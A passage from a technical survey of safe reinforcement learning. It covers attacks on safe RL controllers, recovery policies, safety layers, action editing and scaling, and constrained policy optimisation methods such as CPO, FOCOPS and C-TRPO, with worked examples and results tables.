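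Both attacks use the agent's own critics to find the perturbation, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses these attacks as baselines for newer ones. An attacker may not need access to the critics. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker has only recordings of the controller behaving safely and a similar environment to practise in. The attacker uses these to learn an imitation of the controller and an estimate of its safety constraint. Perturbations that work on the imitation also make the real controller violate its constraint.

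Liu and colleagues defend the agent by training it on perturbed observations, which helped it stay within its constraints under attack in their simulated control tasks. Masking alone is unlikely to help much, because the critic usually receives the same corrupted observation as the policy, so it checks the proposed action against a state the robot isn't in.

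## What the agent does when an action is rejected

When a safety critic rejects an action, the agent needs another one. SQRL and CSC draw more actions from the same policy until one passes. This works badly if the policy rarely proposes anything safe, for example if a robot that has learned to drive forwards suddenly has to reverse. Other methods hand control to a separate recovery policy, move the rejected action to the nearest safe one, use a second network to edit it, or scale it down.

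Suppose a robot is 25 centimetres from a staircase and must stay at least 20 centimetres away. It sets its speed towards the stairs and its sideways speed ten times a second, and its wheels respond at once. Its policy proposes 1 metre per second towards the stairs and 0.5 sideways, which would leave it 15 centimetres from the stairs. The table shows what each method might do instead.

| Replacement | Speed towards the stairs (m/s) | Sideways speed (m/s) |
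|---|---|---|
| Recovery policy | −1 | 0 |
| Nearest safe action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edit by a second network | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Scaling each component | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scaling and choosing the nearest safe action give the same result here, but they differ if the robot is already too close. At 15 centimetres, the nearest safe action is to reverse at 0.5 metres per second, while scaling can at most stop the robot.

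### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy minimises the failure probability estimated by a safety critic, which learns from the same Bellman equation as SQRL's critic. The policies are separate because a single policy trained on both goals has to compromise between them and may do worse at the task.

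The agent starts with offline examples of violations. These don't need to show the task done well, so a simple script can produce them. For the navigation tasks, the script placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The script for this task guided the gripper towards the block and added noise to its movements once it was close. The resulting dataset had 20,000 steps, of which 363 contained violations. The critic and the recovery policy train on the offline data first, then keep learning during the task.

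The critic's estimate $Q_{\text{risk}}$ and a threshold $\epsilon$ divide all pairs of states and actions into a safe set and a recovery set:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}} = \{(s,a) : Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \epsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}} = \text{all other pairs}$$

One state can appear in both sets with different actions. Near the stairs, driving sideways may be in the safe set and driving forwards in the recovery set. At each step the task policy proposes an action $a^{\text{task}}$, and the agent executes

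$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^{\text{task}}_t & \text{if } (s_t, a^{\text{task}}_t) \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}} \\ a^{\text{rec}}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Control returns to the task policy as soon as it proposes an action that passes. The recovery policy can be model-free or model-based. The model-free version is a network that outputs the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based version uses a learned model of the environment to plan several steps ahead and chooses the plan with the lowest total risk.

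### Learning in an altered environment

For the task policy, these substitutions amount to a change in how the environment responds:

$$P_{\text{rec}}(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } (s,a) \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}} \\ P(s' \mid s,a^{\text{rec}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the crossing example, with a threshold of 0.05, the critic rejects the bridge and the recovery policy waits, because waiting carries no risk. In the altered environment, choosing the bridge therefore earns 0, while the detour still earns 0.882.

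Thananjeyan and colleagues ask how the task policy can make progress in this environment. Suppose the agent proposes crossing the bridge, waits instead, and records that it waited and earned nothing. The record is accurate but contains no information about crossing the bridge. If the task policy started with a high estimate for crossing, nothing would correct it, and the agent could propose crossing and then wait in every episode.

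Recovery RL relabels the rejected action. It trains the task policy on $(s_t, a^{\text{task}}_t, s_{t+1}, r_t)$, with the proposed action in place of the executed one. If the agent proposes crossing a bridge and is stopped, the data record that it chose the bridge and earned nothing, so the estimated value of crossing falls and the agent tries something else. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the executed action, so that they learn the real risk of each action. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed a block-lifting task.

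With relabelling, the task policy can learn which proposed actions bring no reward, but it still has to find one that does. If the critic rejects every route to the goal, none of them brings any reward, and the policy can't learn from the data to prefer one over another.

The altered environment also keeps changing, because the critic and the recovery policy are still learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that overriding unsafe actions during training doesn't reduce performance in the long run, but it assumes a fixed and perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action might lead out of the feasible states. The trained policy, run with the same filter, then gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In the crossing, that policy is to wait. The proof doesn't cover a learned critic with a threshold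 above zero, which allows the detour.

### What Recovery RL achieved

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In three, a point has to get past obstacles or through a maze, and in a fourth it does so from images alone. The other two are the block-lifting task and a version of it with a moving arm that the gripper must avoid. An episode ends when the agent violates a constraint.

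They compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five earlier safe methods. One of the five subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four (Lagrangian relaxation, RSPO, RCPO and SQRL) use the same pre-trained critic as Recovery RL, but train a single policy on a weighted combination of reward and risk. The main measure was

$$\frac{\text{successes so far} + 1}{\text{violations so far} + 1}$$

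In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, averaged over ten runs. In the two block tasks, only the model-based version performed this well.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot. The robot had to use camera images to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times the next best, but the comparison included only the unconstrained learner and Lagrangian relaxation, with three runs each.

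The ratio can be misleading. An agent that never moves scores 1, the same as an agent with 500 successes and 500 violations. A rollout that runs out of time adds to neither count, so it leaves the ratio unchanged. When violations are rare, small differences change the ratio a lot. Going from one violation to none doubles it. The ratio also excludes violations in the offline data. The separate totals are more informative. They show, for instance, that with the moving arm Recovery RL completed fewer tasks than the most successful alternative.

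Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. In the block-lifting task without the moving arm, it was the recovery policy in over 95% of cases. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the task policy was always in control, so the critic had not detected the danger.

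### Moving to the nearest safe action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a "safety layer" after the policy, which changes each action as little as possible to satisfy the constraints. It works with measurable quantities such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. A small network predicts the next value of such a signal $\bar{c}$ from the current one:

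$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The vector $g(s)$ gives the effect of each component of the action on the signal. It can depend on the state in a complicated way, but the prediction is linear in the action, which makes the correction easy to calculate. If the policy proposes $\mu$ and the signal must stay below a limit $C$, the layer solves

$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C$$

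If $\mu$ already satisfies the constraint, it stays as it is. Otherwise the nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, take the Lagrangian

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(\bar{c}(s) + g(s)^\top a - C\big)$$

and set its derivative with respect to $a$ to zero, which gives $a^* = \mu - \lambda g(s)$. Substituting this into $\bar{c}(s) + g(s)^\top a^* = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

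$$\lambda = \left[\frac{g(s)^\top \mu + \bar{c}(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right]^+$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. The plus sign means that negative values become zero, so an action within the limit is not corrected.

For the robot near the stairs, let the signal be minus its distance from them in metres, so $\bar{c} = -0.25$ and $C = -0.2$. At 1 metre per second, the robot covers 0.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so $g = (0.1, 0)$. The proposed action $(1, 0.5)$ would raise the signal 0.05 above the limit, so $\lambda = 0.05/0.01 = 5$ and the corrected action is $(1, 0.5) - 5 \times (0.1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5)$.

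With several constraints, the layer calculates $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is right only if at most one constraint needs a correction at a time. It could fail in a corner between two walls, although Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their tests.

The layer was tested in four simulated tasks, two with a ball following a target and two with a spaceship flying to one. The signal model was first trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The agent then learned each task in ten separate runs without any violations. In the spaceship tasks, the agent learned to reach the target only with the layer, because without it the ship kept hitting walls and having to start again.

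The count of zero violations doesn't include the random episodes, which ended whenever they broke a constraint. The result also depended on setting limits a little inside the real boundaries, because the layer predicts only one step ahead. A robot that needs 50 centimetres to stop would need a margin at least that wide.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, independently compared Recovery RL and the safety layer on six simulated tasks. They also tested their own method, USL, which trains the policy with a penalty on risk and then makes up to 20 small corrections to each action. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps after training.

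| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | Recovery RL | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Navigation among hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Driving | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The two older methods, the safety layer and Recovery RL, both helped, but the safety layer made almost no difference in the navigation task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its linear model and to the fact that it looks only one step ahead. Their cost signal probably contributed too, since it was always 0 or 1 and didn't change gradually as the agent approached danger, as a distance would. They attribute Recovery RL's violations mainly to errors in its critic. USL was the safest, but in the navigation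 task it earned less than half the return of the unconstrained agent.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the task policy and the recovery policy can work against each other and leave the agent stuck near the edge of the safe region, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Action aliasing

In the stairs example, the safety layer turns every proposal with a sideways speed of 0.5 and a forward speed above 0.5 into the same action, $(0.5, 0.5)$. Proposing 0.6 metres per second towards the stairs has the same result as proposing 5, so the agent gets no evidence that 0.6 is closer to being acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Recovery RL has the same problem. Its recovery action depends on the state and not on the proposal, so relabelling gives every rejected proposal in a state the same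 outcome.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with a projection, which corrects an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. In the first, safeguarding the environment, the agent learns from the actions it proposed and treats the projection as part of the environment's dynamics, much as in relabelling. All aliased proposals, those corrected to the same safe action, then have the same true value. An accurate critic is therefore flat in the direction of the correction and gives the policy no gradient along it.

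The other is to safeguard the policy. The projection becomes the policy's last layer, the critic judges the executed action, and the training signal passes back through the projection. With one linear constraint, the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal is

$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \mu} = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

Near the stairs, this matrix has a 0 for the forward speed and a 1 for the sideways speed. The policy can learn to change its sideways speed, but it gets no signal about its forward speed.

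In theory, both approaches have the same optimal value, and for some algorithms with random policies they produce identical updates. With deterministic policies, they differ in practice because the derivative of the projection is exactly zero in the blocked direction, while a learned critic is only roughly flat there, and its errors can leave a slope for the policy to follow. In tests with the deterministic algorithm TD3, safeguarding the environment did clearly better in three of four simulated tasks and about equally well in the fourth, balancing a pendulum.

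The usual remedy when safeguarding the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1, the penalty near the stairs is 0.25 for proposing a forward speed of 1 and 0.16 for proposing 0.9, so the agent has an incentive to slow down. Too large a weight can reduce the return, as it did considerably in the pendulum task.

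When the policy is safeguarded, a similar term in its training loss moves proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict future penalties, which can move proposals inside the set. With the better of these two remedies, safeguarding the policy matched or beat the penalised alternative in all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* also adds a loss that draws proposals towards the corrected actions.

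An agent can also learn only from the actions it executes. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) warns that a critic can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter has corrected their consequences, which would be dangerous if the policy later ran without the filter. Its method trains the policy to imitate the safe actions the agent took, with more weight on those that turned out well. More generally, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the learning rule determines whether an agent ignores such interventions or learns to avoid them.

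### Editing the action

A hard switch to a fixed fallback makes the executed action independent of the policy, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) therefore proposes a smooth transition between the policy's action and the fallback. An editing network can also keep part of the action the policy proposed.

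Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, introduce SEditor, in which one network proposes an action $\hat{a}$ to maximise reward and a second network outputs a change $\Delta a$. If each component of an action must lie between $-A$ and $A$, the agent executes

$$a = \text{clip}(\hat{a} + 2\Delta a,\; -A,\; A)$$

where "clip" cuts off anything outside the range. The factor of 2 lets the editor move an action all the way from one end of the range to the other. When no danger is near, the editor only has to output zero.

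The editor trains to reduce predicted future violations, so it can act well before the danger is one step away. It also tries to keep the loss of task value small:

$$\max\big(0,\; Q(s,\hat{a}) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Keeping the edited action as close as possible to the proposal can hurt performance on the task. A car heading for an obstacle might have to steer equally far left or right to avoid it, when only one direction leads towards the goal. In a racing task with obstacles, an editor that minimised distance from the proposal barely increased its reward. In 12 navigation tasks, whether the editor minimised this distance made little difference.

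Yu and colleagues set a target of one violation per 2,000 steps. In some navigation tasks, SEditor had up to 200 times fewer violations than an unconstrained agent with a similar success rate. A single policy network of twice the size did worse overall, so the benefit doesn't come just from more parameters. SEditor starts without any safety data, so it commits violations during training before it meets the target. Its violation rate also sometimes rose above the target later.

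*FAITH* (2026) uses a network to edit actions, because calculating the nearest safe action takes a lot of computation when actions have many components. The network barely changes actions at first, and safety gets more weight as training goes on. The reliability of the edits depends on both the learned critic and the network.

### Scaling the action down

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, train a "regulator" network that multiplies each component of the proposed action by a factor $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1. If the regulator only minimised predicted cost, it could set every factor close to zero and stop the robot from moving. Its loss therefore has a second term:

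$$\beta\, Q_C(s, \rho \odot a) - \kappa \sum_i \log \rho_i$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying component by component, and $Q_C$ is the predicted future cost. The logarithm makes the loss grow without limit as any factor approaches zero. Dawood and colleagues got the best balance with $\beta = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.0015$. Larger values of $\kappa$ allowed larger actions and more violations.

The second term rules out a factor of exactly zero, but not a very small one. Suppose an action has one component and a predicted cost of $k\rho$, proportional to the factor. The loss is then lowest at $\rho = \kappa/(\beta k)$, or $0.00015/k$ at these settings. If the full action has a predicted cost of 0.01, the regulator cuts it to 1.5% of its size, which is almost a standstill. The method should work much better when slow movement has no predicted cost, because the logarithm then increases the factor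 until the predicted cost starts to rise.

In the main tests, five simulated robots had to move forwards and incurred a cost only above a speed limit. In a separate robustness test, the agent had a return of 2,571 and a total cost of 412 after a million steps without added noise. Strong noise in its observations and actions lowered the return to 1,510 and raised the cost to 849. A version with a single factor for the whole action failed to learn with the humanoid robot, probably because some joints need more restraint than others.

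Dawood and colleagues report up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods. That figure comes from a two-legged walking robot, where they compared the regulator with PPO-PID, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training. Compared with SEditor on the same robot, the reduction was about threefold. When they combined the regulator with SAC instead of TD3, its cost was about twice SEditor's. Each result is an average of only three runs.

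Unlike Recovery RL, this method stores the executed action. Scaling also avoids complete aliasing, because with a fixed factor of 0.5, a change in the proposal still changes the executed action by half as much. But the signal weakens when the factor is close to zero.

The method assumes that smaller actions are safer. This is reasonable for limits on speed or joint strain, but a robot rolling towards stairs has to brake, and reducing its motor force to zero would let it keep rolling. Dawood and colleagues leave constraints that don't depend on the size of the action to future work.

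## Constrained policy optimisation with a trust region

Blocking or correcting actions does not stop the policy from proposing dangerous ones. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead restricts how the policy itself changes. After the agent has run its current policy, the algorithm searches nearby policies for the one with the highest expected return whose expected cost is within a set limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose method to guarantee that every policy during training, not just the last, approximately stays within the cost limit.

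### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The algorithm must estimate a candidate policy's expected cost before the agent runs it, because running an unsafe policy would cause the damage the algorithm is meant to prevent. But all the data come from the current policy, and a different policy visits different states.

In the earlier crossing example, the agent chooses between waiting and the detour, and at the halfway point it chooses between the careful step (risk 0.02) and the jump (risk 0.5). The current policy takes the detour in 20% of runs and jumps in 10% of the cases where it gets halfway. Its risk from the halfway point is 0.068, so its risk per run is 0.2 × 0.068 = 0.0136. A candidate policy takes the detour in 50% of runs and jumps in 20% of those cases. Its risk from the halfway point is 0.116, so its risk per run is 0.058, which is over a budget of 0.05.

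CPO estimates the candidate's cost from the advantages $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$, the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ once and then going back to the current policy $\pi$. An exact identity links them to the expected cost $J_C$ of any new policy $\pi'$:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\; a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The algorithm can correct the old data for the new policy's different actions by reweighting each recorded action by $\pi'(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$, but it can't easily correct for the different states the new policy would visit. CPO therefore replaces $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^{\pi}$, the shares under the current policy, and the result is called a surrogate.

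In the crossing, without discounting, the surrogate starts from the current risk of 0.0136. Taking the detour more often adds 0.3 × 0.068 = 0.0204. Jumping more often raises the risk from the halfway point by 0.048. The surrogate multiplies this increase by 0.2, the old probability of getting there, and so adds only 0.0096. Its total is 0.0436, which is within the budget, although the true risk is 0.058.

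The error is proportional to the product of two changes, so it shrinks faster than either change when both get smaller. If the candidate made half of each change, with 35% detours and 15% jumps, the error would fall to a quarter, from 0.0144 to 0.0036.

### Limiting the change

Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost exceeds the surrogate by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\big]$$

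$D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities in a state. $\epsilon_C$, written $A_{\max}$ in CSC's bound, is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because a changed action can lead the agent into different states for many steps afterwards, and the other because the errors add up over the whole rollout.

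An update that kept the surrogate plus this error term within the budget would satisfy the constraint every time, provided the first policy did. With a discount near 1, however, the term is so large that the policy could hardly move. CPO leaves it out of the constraint and limits the size of the change directly:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

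$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The last condition defines the trust region. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. In a single state it equals $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\big(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_k(a \mid s)\big)$, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed. Raising the probability of the detour from 0.2 to just under 0.26 gives a divergence of 0.01, the limit in CPO's experiments. The change from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.22, far above that limit.

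### Solving for the update

Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO simplifies it. Let $x$ be the change in the network's parameters, $g$ the gradient of the reward surrogate, $b$ the gradient of the cost surrogate, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds the budget, which is negative if there is room to spare. For small steps, reward and cost are roughly linear in $x$. The divergence is roughly quadratic, because both its value and its slope are zero at the current policy. With $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives, the problem becomes

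$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta$$

Attach a multiplier $\nu$ to the cost limit and $\lambda$ to the trust region, and set the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $x$ to zero:

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\lambda} H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$$

The step follows the reward gradient minus $\nu$ times the cost gradient. Substituting it back gives the dual problem, which has only two unknowns, however many parameters the network has:

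$$\min_{\lambda,\nu \ge 0}\; \frac{q - 2\nu r + \nu^2 s}{2\lambda} - \nu c + \lambda\delta, \qquad q = g^\top H^{-1} g,\quad r = g^\top H^{-1} b,\quad s = b^\top H^{-1} b$$

If the best step for reward already satisfies the cost limit, then $\nu = 0$ and $\lambda = \sqrt{q/2\delta}$. If the cost limit is binding,

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - c^2/s}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{r + \lambda c}{s}$$

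Suppose a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.005$, so a step can be at most 0.1 long. Let $g = (4, 3)$ and $b = (1, 0)$, so increasing either parameter raises the reward, but only increasing the first raises the cost. The policy is 0.06 below its budget, so $c = -0.06$. The best step for reward alone is $(0.08, 0.06)$, which would exceed the budget by 0.02. With the cost limit, $\lambda = 37.5$, $\nu = 1.75$ and the step is $(0.06, 0.08)$. This step uses exactly the remaining budget and moves further along the second parameter, which does not affect the cost. The predicted gain in reward falls only from 0.50 to 0.48.

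In a real network $H$ is too large to invert, so CPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ iteratively with the conjugate gradient method. It then shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates of cost and divergence meet their limits. This check still relies on the surrogate, so it can't detect the kind of error in the crossing example.

Sometimes no step in the trust region brings the cost back within the budget. This happens when the policy is over budget and $c^2/s > 2\delta$. CPO then ignores reward and takes the longest permitted step that lowers the cost:

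$$x^* = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\; H^{-1} b$$

If the two-parameter policy were 0.15 over its budget, this step would be $(-0.1, 0)$ and would leave it 0.05 over.

### The worst-case violation

The KL limit also limits the total variation distance, which is on average at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Putting this into the error term gives CPO's guarantee, which CSC reuses:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

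With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows the policy to exceed its budget by up to about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost of a rollout is at most 100, so every policy satisfies the bound when $\epsilon_C$ is above about 0.07. With the discount of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, the multiple is about 5,600. Their budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10.

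The bound does show that the excess goes to zero as the trust region shrinks, although slowly. For a given $\epsilon_C$, lowering the limit on the excess by a factor of ten requires a $\delta$ a hundred times smaller. The bound also shows that errors don't accumulate from one update to the next, because each update starts from the cost of the current policy and aims for the same budget.

In practice the guarantee is weaker still. It assumes exact values for the current policy's cost and advantages and an exact solution to the update, but CPO estimates the cost and advantages from samples and solves the update approximately. The guarantee also doesn't cover updates where no feasible step exists.

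### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in 2017 on simulated robots, using small neural networks with two hidden layers. In the Circle task, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In the Gather task, it earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point-shaped agent and a four-legged robot learned both tasks, and a humanoid learned only Circle.

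CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations, and almost exactly on it for the point-shaped agent. An unconstrained learner, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), broke the limits, which confirmed that the tasks involved a real trade-off. A method that adjusts its penalty each round usually ended within the limits, but was less consistent during training.

Fixed penalties did much worse than CPO. When the four-legged robot ran in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high constraint costs, while a weight of 5 kept it from learning to earn any reward. CPO calculates a new weight $\nu$ at every update, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

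In these results, except those for the point-shaped agent in Gather, the cost that CPO kept near the limit included a safety margin. A second network predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and CPO added this prediction to the real cost. Without the margin, CPO still came close to satisfying the limits. The estimates of cost advantages also needed tuning, because an unsuitable setting for the more complex robots made CPO greatly overestimate the cost gradient and take unsafe steps.

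### Updates without second derivatives

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than the usual multiplier method but harder to implement. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon note in *CSPO* (2026) that CPO's calculations with $H$ require a lot of computation, and that simpler methods can do as well or better on standard control tasks.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid $H$ altogether. Their method, FOCOPS, first asks which policy would solve CPO's update if it could be any assignment of probabilities to actions, and not only one that the network can represent. That problem has a near-explicit solution:

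$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Each action's probability grows with its reward advantage and shrinks with its cost advantage. FOCOPS then trains the network to match $\pi^*$ by ordinary gradient descent. The table applies the formula to the original crossing, starting from a uniformly random choice, with $\lambda = 1$.

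| Weight on cost $\nu$ | Wait | Bridge | Detour | Risk | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.040 | 0.594 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.050 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.041 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.034 | 0.659 |

A higher weight on cost moves probability from the bridge to the detour, but also to waiting.

CPO's worst-case bound holds for $\pi^*$, but not necessarily for the network that approximates it. FOCOPS keeps the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed. After each round, it raises the multiplier $\nu$ slightly if the measured cost was over the limit and lowers it slightly otherwise, whereas CPO calculates this weight exactly at each update.

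FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO in each of six simulated walking and swimming tasks with a speed limit. Its reward ranged from about 10% higher than CPO's for a two-legged running robot (1,612 against 1,471) to more than double for a two-legged walker (2,486 against 1,040). CPO's average cost was below the limit in all six tasks, but FOCOPS slightly exceeded it in two, by about 3% in the worse case. In two Circle tasks, both methods kept to the limit of 50, and FOCOPS earned 966 against CPO's 391 with the four-legged robot and 1,106 against 671 with the humanoid.

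### Slowing down before the limit

In CPO, the cost limit has no effect on an update until the step would cross it. The policy can therefore approach the limit without shortening its steps, and it overshoots if the cost estimate is slightly too low. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this is why CPO tends to oscillate around the limit. Their method, C-TRPO, reshapes the trust region so that steps towards the limit get shorter as the policy approaches it.

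To do this, it adds a barrier to the divergence:

$$\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) + \beta\,\bar{D}_{\phi}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

Let $m$ be the remaining margin below the limit and $a$ the predicted rise in cost. With a logarithmic barrier, the extra term is

$$\bar{D}_{\phi} = \frac{m-a}{m} - \log\frac{m-a}{m} - 1$$

The barrier is zero for an update that leaves the cost unchanged and goes to infinity as the update uses up the margin. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a single update can use at most about 13% of the margin, and the next can use at most about 13% of what is left, so the estimated cost never reaches the limit. C-TRPO's experiments used a gentler barrier, which stays finite up to the limit but still rules out updates that exceed it.

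The estimates can be wrong, so the policy sometimes exceeds the cost limit. C-TRPO then minimises cost alone, as CPO does, but continues until the cost has fallen to 80% of the limit, because stopping at the limit could leave the policy stuck there.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. Four tasks involve walking or running robots with a speed limit, and the other four involve navigation. They measured cost regret, the sum over all training rounds of the amount by which the expected cost exceeded the cost limit. Staying under the limit in one round does not offset exceeding it in another.

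| Task | Regret, CPO | Regret, C-TRPO | Return, CPO | Return, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,324 | 244 | 3,107 | 3,099 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,142 | 105 | 2,824 | 2,834 |
| Hopper | 3,568 | 1,056 | 1,696 | 1,669 |
| Humanoid | 117 | 186 | 5,570 | 5,513 |
| CarButton | 6,067 | 6,300 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| PointGoal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| RacecarCircle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| PointPush | 2,701 | 2,626 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

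C-TRPO cut the regret by 70% to 91% in the first three tasks with almost no loss of return, but it made little difference in most of the navigation tasks. This is probably because C-TRPO depends heavily on accurate estimates of the cost advantage, and a collision with a hazard is harder to predict than a robot's speed. The longer recovery phase doesn't account for all of the improvement, since C-TRPO without it averaged less regret across the tasks than CPO with it.

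### The central path

A known drawback of barriers is that if the objective always includes a bonus for keeping away from the limit, the policy that maximises it keeps too far away. Suppose the agent in the crossing mixes the bridge and the detour to maximise its expected return plus $\mu \log m$, with a budget of 0.05. The best mixture leaves a margin of about $4.4\mu$. The agent takes the bridge 10% of the time at $\mu = 0.005$ and 32% of the time at $\mu = 0.001$. It reaches the true optimum of 3/8 only as $\mu$ goes to zero.

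The solutions for all values of $\mu$ form the central path, which stays inside the safe region and meets the limit only at the end. C-TRPO puts its barrier in the trust region rather than the objective, so the barrier affects how the policy moves but not which policy is best. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Milosevic and colleagues prove that with exact estimates and infinitely small steps, a policy that starts inside the limit stays inside it and converges to the best policy the limit allows.

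Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, turn this into a simpler method, C3PO. It uses the loss function of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that needs only first derivatives, and adds a penalty:

$$\kappa\,\max\big(0,\; a - \min(m,\, wm)\big)$$

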